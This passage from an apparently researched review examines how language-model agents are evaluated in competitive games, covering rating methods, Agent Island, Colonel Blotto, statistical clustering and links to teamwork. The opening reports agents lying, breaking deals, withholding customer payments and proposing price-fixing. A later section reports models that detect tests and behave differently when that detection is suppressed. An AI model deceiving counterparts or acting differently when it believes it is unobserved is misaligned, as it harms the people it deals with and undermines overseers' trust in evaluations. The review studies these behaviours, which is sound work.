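Some people don't find these results worrying, because players are supposed to lie in Mafia, and an agent told to make as much money as possible is following its instructions when it breaks a deal that nothing enforces. The large differences between games support this view. Claude Opus 4.6 never acted against its announcements in one of Shi and colleagues' games but did so most of the time in another, so it doesn't seem to have a general tendency to deceive. Agents also often recognise that they are in a simulation. Fable 5, for example, considered not paying a customer because customers were "part of the simulation anyway".

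Others think that games reveal a disposition that could also appear in real work. Models behave very differently under the same incentives, as Claude and Gemini did in LieCraft, and Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 did in the Arena. If deception were simply good play, it should help a player win, but it didn't predict victory in Among Us, and Fable 5 finished last. An agent may misjudge what will help it win. But in one run Fable 5 wrote that price-fixing was unethical and illegal "even in a simulation", and later considered proposing it as "market stabilization", so knowing that it was in a simulation doesn't fully explain its behaviour.

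In Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation*, an Andon Labs co-founder says that people playing a video game know it isn't real, but that it is less clear that models reliably make this distinction. Habits learned in training could also carry over from one setting to another. In *Moloch's Bargain*, models trained on winning messages usually became more misleading, despite prompts to stay truthful.

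Models differ in how often they deceive, but a model's rate depends so much on the game that its rate in one game does little to predict its rate in another, let alone in a real business. Seyedin and colleagues found that Qwen lied just as often when the prompt described the other players as real people, but this result comes from one model in one game, and the model may not have treated that description as true.

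Researchers could better separate the two explanations by adding a one-sentence rule to the same games that all statements to other players must be true, with no penalty for breaking it. An agent that lies only because the game allows it should then stop. If it continues, the permissive rules were not the reason. Researchers could also permit lying but make it unprofitable, which would show whether an agent deceives only when it expects to gain.

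## Comparing agents across games and with people

Win rates are a poor way to compare agents that play different opponents, because an agent can win often by facing weak ones. Many researchers rank models by win rate, but rating methods try to correct for differences in opponents' strength.

### From a finishing order to a rating

The Plackett–Luce model gives each player a positive number, its strength. A player's chance of finishing first is its strength divided by the total strength of everyone in the game. The same rule applies to second place, with the winner removed.

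Suppose players A, B and C have strengths of 5, 3 and 2. A comes first with probability 5/10, or 0.5. The other two strengths add up to 5, so B then comes second with probability 3/5, or 0.6. The order A, B, C therefore has probability 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. The reverse order has probability 2/10 × 3/8 = 0.075.

Researchers estimate the players' strengths by finding the values that make the observed finishing orders most likely. If A, B, C is the only result so far, doubling A's strength raises the probability of that order from 0.30 to 0.40, and raising it further always improves the fit, so the estimate of A's strength grows without limit. Bayesian versions of the method avoid this by starting every player at the same strength and adjusting it only as far as the results justify.

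TrueSkill, which Microsoft developed to match players of online games, represents each player's skill by an average and an uncertainty. In *MINDGAMES* (2026), a report on a competition between language-model agents, every agent starts with an average of 25 and an uncertainty of about 8.3. After each game, the winners' averages rise and the losers' fall. The changes are larger if the result was surprising or the player's skill is still uncertain. TrueSkill also handles ties and teams. Because it updates after every game, the order of the games can affect the ratings, whereas a Plackett–Luce fit uses all the games at once.

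Both methods assume that one number per player is enough. In the example, A is 5/3 times as likely to win as B, whether or not C is playing. That would not hold if C always helped B.

### Agent Island

In *Agent Island* (Murphy, 2026), seven models at a time play a game based on the television show *Survivor*. In each of five rounds, every player chooses another for a private talk, makes a pitch to the whole group and votes in secret to eliminate someone. The five eliminated players then choose the winner from the last two. A player who survives by betraying others may therefore lose the final vote.

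In the sample game Murphy prints, one player complained in round three that two rivals were using the same phrases and must be coordinating. One of the two had openly mentioned their agreement. Three of the five remaining players voted the complainer out, and both rivals reached the final.

Murphy ran 999 games with 49 models and calculated each model's strength only from who won, so second place counted the same as seventh. GPT-5.5 had the highest strength at 5.64, followed by GPT-5.2 at 3.10 and GPT-5.3-Codex at 2.86. GPT-5.5 won 68 of its 152 games, or 45 percent, compared with the 14 percent expected if all seven players had an equal chance. Under the Plackett–Luce formula, it would win 48 percent of games against six rivals with a strength of 1, but only 28 percent against the six models ranked just below it.

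Counting only winners makes the ratings slow to settle. GPT-5.4 Pro lost the only game it played and still ranked 20th, because its rating started at 1 and a single loss is weak evidence. The 95 percent range for its strength runs from 0.02 to 3.35.

Murphy argues that contests like Agent Island are less prone to two problems with fixed tests. A fixed test can't measure further progress once models answer nearly every question correctly, whereas in Agent Island it is always possible for a new model to beat the current leader. Fixed questions can also end up in a model's training data, which lets the model memorize the answers, but a game against rivals that adapt has no fixed answers to memorize.

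The first argument holds only while models keep improving. Murphy notes that if their skill levels off, the leaders will trade wins. The second argument is true of answers but less so of tactics, because Murphy published the game logs, and a later model trained on them could learn which pitches persuade a jury. Without fixed questions, the scale also lacks a fixed reference point. GPT-5.5's strength of 5.64 is relative to this pool, which changed as Murphy dropped some weak, unreliable or expensive models.

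When the two finalists came from different companies, jurors were 8.3 percentage points more likely to vote for a finalist if it came from their own company. The difference was 15.7 points for OpenAI finalists and 3.7 for Anthropic finalists, though the Anthropic figure could have been chance. All players had anonymous names, so jurors may have recognised a familiar style or found similar reasoning convincing. Eleven of the 49 models were OpenAI's, so GPT-5.5 would probably have had a somewhat lower rating in a pool without the other OpenAI models.

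### What else a rating picks up

In the step game, three players talk in public and then secretly choose to move 1, 3 or 5 steps. Players who choose the same number stay where they are. The first to reach the finish line wins, and if several cross it together, the one with the most steps wins. In *Multi-Agent Step Race Benchmark*, the developer lechmazur rated 68 language-model entries and seven simple programs with TrueSkill, processing the results of the 5,185 matches in 500 random orders.

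GPT-5 came first. A program that never spoke and always chose 5 came 26th, ahead of 43 of the language-model entries. It won 42 percent of its games, counting shared wins as fractions, compared with an even share of 33 percent. Its success depended on rivals choosing other numbers, and three copies of it playing each other would never leave the start.

*MINDGAMES* covers 944 agents from 76 teams in four games. One was a six-player version of Mafia, in which a high rank mostly meant surviving other agents' mistakes. Half of the Mafia games in the final stage contained at least one invalid move. The top agent among the smaller models made errors in 4 of its 130 games, but an opponent made one in 129 of them, and 61 games ended because an opponent forfeited. Games that ended early typically lasted fewer than three turns instead of the expected eight to twelve.

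The three-player prisoner's dilemma had no recorded errors, partly because the program turned every invalid move into cooperation. This keeps games running but makes a confused agent look cooperative. The combined ranking for the other three games compares whole systems rather than underlying models, since a team that had trained an 8-billion-parameter model on those games finished ahead of entries that used GPT-5 without such training.

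A single rating can also miss a particular skill. Mirakhor (2026) analysed more than 8,700 games of Among Us and found that ratings based on wins reflected how well models detected impostors, but not how well they deceived others as impostors.

Using the same opponents each time can make ratings comparable over time. *MINDGAMES* provides a fixed set of strong competition entries with low error rates. A new agent plays 198 games against them in balanced roles, and only its rating changes. Developers could still tune an agent to beat that set, so a high rating wouldn't guarantee success against other opponents.

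### People and models in Colonel Blotto

In *Not Yet*, Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues (2026) varied the opponents directly. They ran three tournaments of Colonel Blotto, a two-player game about dividing resources. Each entrant spread 100 campaign trips over nine states. Whoever made more trips to a state won it, and whoever won more states won the match. Every entry played every other entry once.

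The best entry depends on what everyone else submits, because every division loses to some other. An almost equal split of 11 or 12 trips per state loses to a player who gives up one state and makes 12 trips to each of the others. That plan loses to making 20 trips to each of five states, which in turn loses to making 21 trips to one of those five and a few to each of the four empty ones.

The first tournament had 205 human entries. The second had 207, plus some from language models (the published percentages imply 23). The third had 207 of each. In all three, people took the top ten places. If people and models were equally good, this would happen about one time in three in the second tournament and less than one time in a thousand in the third.

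The average gap was smaller than those rankings suggest. People won an average of 4.52 states per match to the models' 4.36 in the second tournament, and 4.63 to 4.37 in the third. The published scores for the third imply that human entries averaged about 238 points out of a possible 413 and model entries about 175. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 294, Grok 4 291, GPT-5 277 and o3 268, all well above the human average. The best people beat these models, which in turn beat most people's entries on average. Small models such as Llama 3.1 8B, which averaged 67, lowered the models' overall average. The strongest models entered date from 2025.

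The next table shows how different human strategies did as the field changed. It gives the average number of states won per match.

| States that received more than 11 trips | People only | A few models | Half models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4.47 | 4.72 | 5.58 |
| 5 | 4.66 | 4.71 | 4.86 |
| 4 | 4.76 | 4.69 | 4.54 |

Concentrating on four states did best against people and worst of the three when half the field was models. One reason is that 27 percent of model entries in the third tournament made more than 11 trips to only one state, compared with 7 percent of human entries. An almost equal split has the same pattern, and a player with seven moderately strong states wins heavily against an equal split. However, the ranking depends on match results, so a win by seven states counts the same as a win by one. Judged by match results, concentrating on five states and making a few trips to the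 rest did best in all three tournaments.

People hardly adapted to the models. The entry that won the first two tournaments came fourth in the third. People's advantage seems to have come from good general plans and less predictable numbers. In the third tournament, 85 percent of the models' allocations ended in 0, 1 or 2, compared with 62 percent of people's allocations in the first.

*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) reviews fifteen studies and finds that models are usually fairer, more cooperative or closer to equilibrium than people. But such comparisons depend on which models researchers choose. People cooperate about 37 percent of the time in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, according to reviews that Affonso cites, and that figure is near the middle of the range for Affonso's 25 models.

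### Counting games instead of decisions

When a model makes 50 decisions in each of 20 games, those 1,000 decisions provide far less evidence than 1,000 independent ones would, because decisions in the same game share opponents and history. For example, if an early betrayal leads to 40 rounds of defection, those rounds aren't 40 separate pieces of evidence that the model tends to defect.

Statisticians measure this overlap with the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is the share of all variation that lies between games instead of within them. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces the standard correction to Kish's work on surveys in 1965. With *m* decisions per game, it divides the number of decisions by

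1 + (*m* − 1)ρ.

If ρ is 0.3 and each game has 50 decisions, the divisor is 1 + 49 × 0.3 = 15.7. The 1,000 decisions then carry about as much information as 64 independent ones. If the model cooperated half the time, the uncertainty would be about 12 percentage points either way, compared with about 3 if the decisions were treated as independent.

Making the games longer adds few independent decisions. With 100 decisions per game, the 20 games would be worth 65 independent decisions, and no length could bring them above 67. Playing 40 games instead of 20 would roughly double the count, to 127. The correction is an approximation, as *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) points out, but few researchers report ρ or the corrected count, although both are easy to report.

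The effect can be large. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of industrial maintenance advice, has thousands of questions built from far fewer rules. Answers about the same rule were so strongly correlated (ρ was about 0.9) that the whole test gave only as much information as about 130 independent questions. Murphy allowed for this by treating all jury votes from one game as a cluster, but the AI race study did not cluster its decisions.

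### Crossing group size, persona and prize

An experiment can vary group size, persona and prize at the same time and still separate their effects if every combination appears equally often. The safe-or-gamble game, in which players choose between a sure 50 points and a 40 percent chance of 100, suits this design because its best move is easy to calculate.

Researchers could extend the earlier test of prize rules. In that test, the prompt states that all the scripted rivals play safe and gives one of three rules: pay per point, pay for first place only, or equal pay for every place except last. In the extension, one agent would play one round in a group of two, three or five, with no persona, a neutral sentence, a cautious description or a bold one. Playing 50 games of each of the 36 combinations would take 1,800 games.

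Researchers would hold the model version, temperature and odds fixed. The prompt would describe all the rivals in one sentence, so it wouldn't get longer as the group grew. Each player would earn $50 if everyone plays safe, whatever the group size, because Han and colleagues found that multiplying every payoff by the same number can change how models play. The first prize would therefore be $100 with two players, $150 with three and $250 with five.

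The program would randomise the order of the games, the letters that stand for the two moves, and which move the prompt lists first. It would also draw the wording of each persona from several versions.

| Question | Comparison |
|---|---|
| Does a prize for first place change risk-taking? | First place only against pay by the point, with the same group size and persona |
| Does group size matter when it doesn't affect pay? | Two, three and five players, all paid by the point |
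| Does a longer prompt matter? | Neutral sentence against no persona |
| Does the described attitude matter? | Cautious and bold descriptions against the neutral sentence |
| Does a persona weaken the response to the prize? | The effect of the prize with a bold or cautious persona against its effect with the neutral sentence |

As before, gambling helps a player only when the prize goes to first place alone and the player has at least two rivals. With two players, "first place only" and "every place except last" are the same rule, so any difference in play under the two descriptions would come from the wording.

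The agent makes one decision per game, so the analysis needs no correction for clustering within games. Comparing two prize rules would use 600 games for each, giving an uncertainty of at most about 6 percentage points. The last question in the table needs much more data because, for any one persona, it compares four groups of 150 games each, giving an uncertainty of up to 16 points. Researchers who mainly want to know whether personas override incentives should therefore drop some conditions and run more games in the others.

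In a second stage, other agents would replace the scripted rivals. A change in play would show how agents respond to opponents whose moves they have to predict. Researchers would again have to count each game as one observation, because every agent's score would depend on the others' moves. To learn about language models in general, they would also need to repeat the experiment with many models.

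### From games to teamwork

In *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026) tested whether a model's play in games predicts its behaviour elsewhere. They had 41 downloadable models play six ten-player games, then work in teams that analysed data and wrote scientific reports on a shared budget. A language model scored the reports from 0 to 1 for accuracy, quality and completeness.

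Kumar and colleagues found that play in the games was related to the reports even after they controlled for model size and scores on three standard tests. But they found no simple link between cooperation and good work. The table shows how much each score differed for a model one standard deviation higher on a measure.

| Behaviour in the game | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
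| More effort when the lowest effort sets everyone's payoff | +0.02 | −0.04 | −0.10 |
| More taken from a pool that also funds the other group | −0.02 | −0.16 | −0.23 |
| More taken from a common resource | −0.07 | +0.65 | no clear link |
| More taken from a common resource when players can punish each other | +0.02 | −0.52 | +0.31 |
| More given to the player's own group | −0.05 | +0.15 | −0.27 |

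Only the second measure has an effect in the same direction on all three scores, and it reflects more than greed. Each player also uses its withdrawal to fund the quality of its own work, and if everyone takes the same whole number of units, both groups fail if that number is below 6. The figures of +0.65 and −0.52 are implausibly large for scores that run from 0 to 1. They come from two nearly identical measures, and a statistical model that includes both can give them large effects that mostly cancel out.

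The clustering problem applies here too. The analysis used 3,473 combinations of model and working conditions, but a model's play in the games is the same in all of its combinations. The evidence for any link between game play and the results therefore comes from only 41 models. The formula Kumar and colleagues give has no term for similarities among results from the same model, so their uncertainty ranges are probably too narrow.

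The study reports only an association, since a capable model might do well in both the games and the scientific work for other reasons. One part of the study comes closer to testing cause and effect by prompting agents to think about what others believed and wanted. In the games, this moved their play slightly closer to what was best for everyone. In the scientific work, the same kind of prompt made reports slightly more complete but had no clear effect on accuracy or quality. A stronger test would use the games to predict the results of models outside the original 41.

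### Suspecting a test

Results from games may also fail to apply in other settings if models behave differently when they detect a test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for signs of such detection inside six downloadable models. A simple measurement of each model's internal activity distinguished test questions from ordinary conversations better than chance. Yet the models' answers showed signs of detecting a test at most 6 percent of the time, and the internal measurement hardly predicted when. The measurement may partly have picked up style, since benchmark questions don't read like ordinary chats.

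There is some evidence that models behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which Anthropic altered Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity to suppress its tendency to mention being tested. The model then became more likely to misbehave in some scenarios designed to tempt it. Heidari and colleagues report that an outside evaluator declined to assess the alignment of one leading model because the model mentioned being tested so often.

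A persona might also affect how strongly an agent suspects it is being tested. In *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026), the character that most often remarked on being tested was the one described as wary of exploitation. This is weak evidence, because each character answered each question only once, in one long conversation. If the effect is real, an experiment that compares cautious and bold personas could also be varying their suspicion of a test.

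None of this work used games with several competitors. In such games the agent usually knows it is playing a game, so it is more useful to ask whether it would act the same way if the money or the customers were real. Researchers could vary whether the prompt describes them as real, but an agent may not believe the prompt.

### When the model is replaced

Companies replace models within months, and the new version may play differently. Affonso found that cooperation fell across OpenAI's models, but this partly reflects a change of size, because the comparison starts with a "mini" model and ends with a smaller "nano" one. Among the mini models alone, cooperation still fell from 50.3 percent in GPT-4o Mini to 38.5 percent in GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3 percent in GPT-5 Mini. The larger and more recent GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4 percent of the time. Anthropic's four larger models, by contrast, all cooperated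 between 69.0 and 71.5 percent of the time.

A cooperation rate measured in a retired model is a historical record and, at best, a first guess at its successor's rate. Calculations about the game itself hold whichever model plays, so a prize for first place will still reward gambling in a group of five. Faults in a method, such as a prompt that never states a goal, also remain faults. An effect that appeared in many models from several companies is more likely to recur than one found in a single model, but it still needs to be checked in new models.

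That check can take little work if the original researchers saved their prompts and game positions, since anyone can then test the new model on the same positions. Downloadable models can serve as fixed opponents for years, as long as someone keeps a copy. Once a company withdraws a model that ran only on its own servers, nobody else can repeat the games it played.
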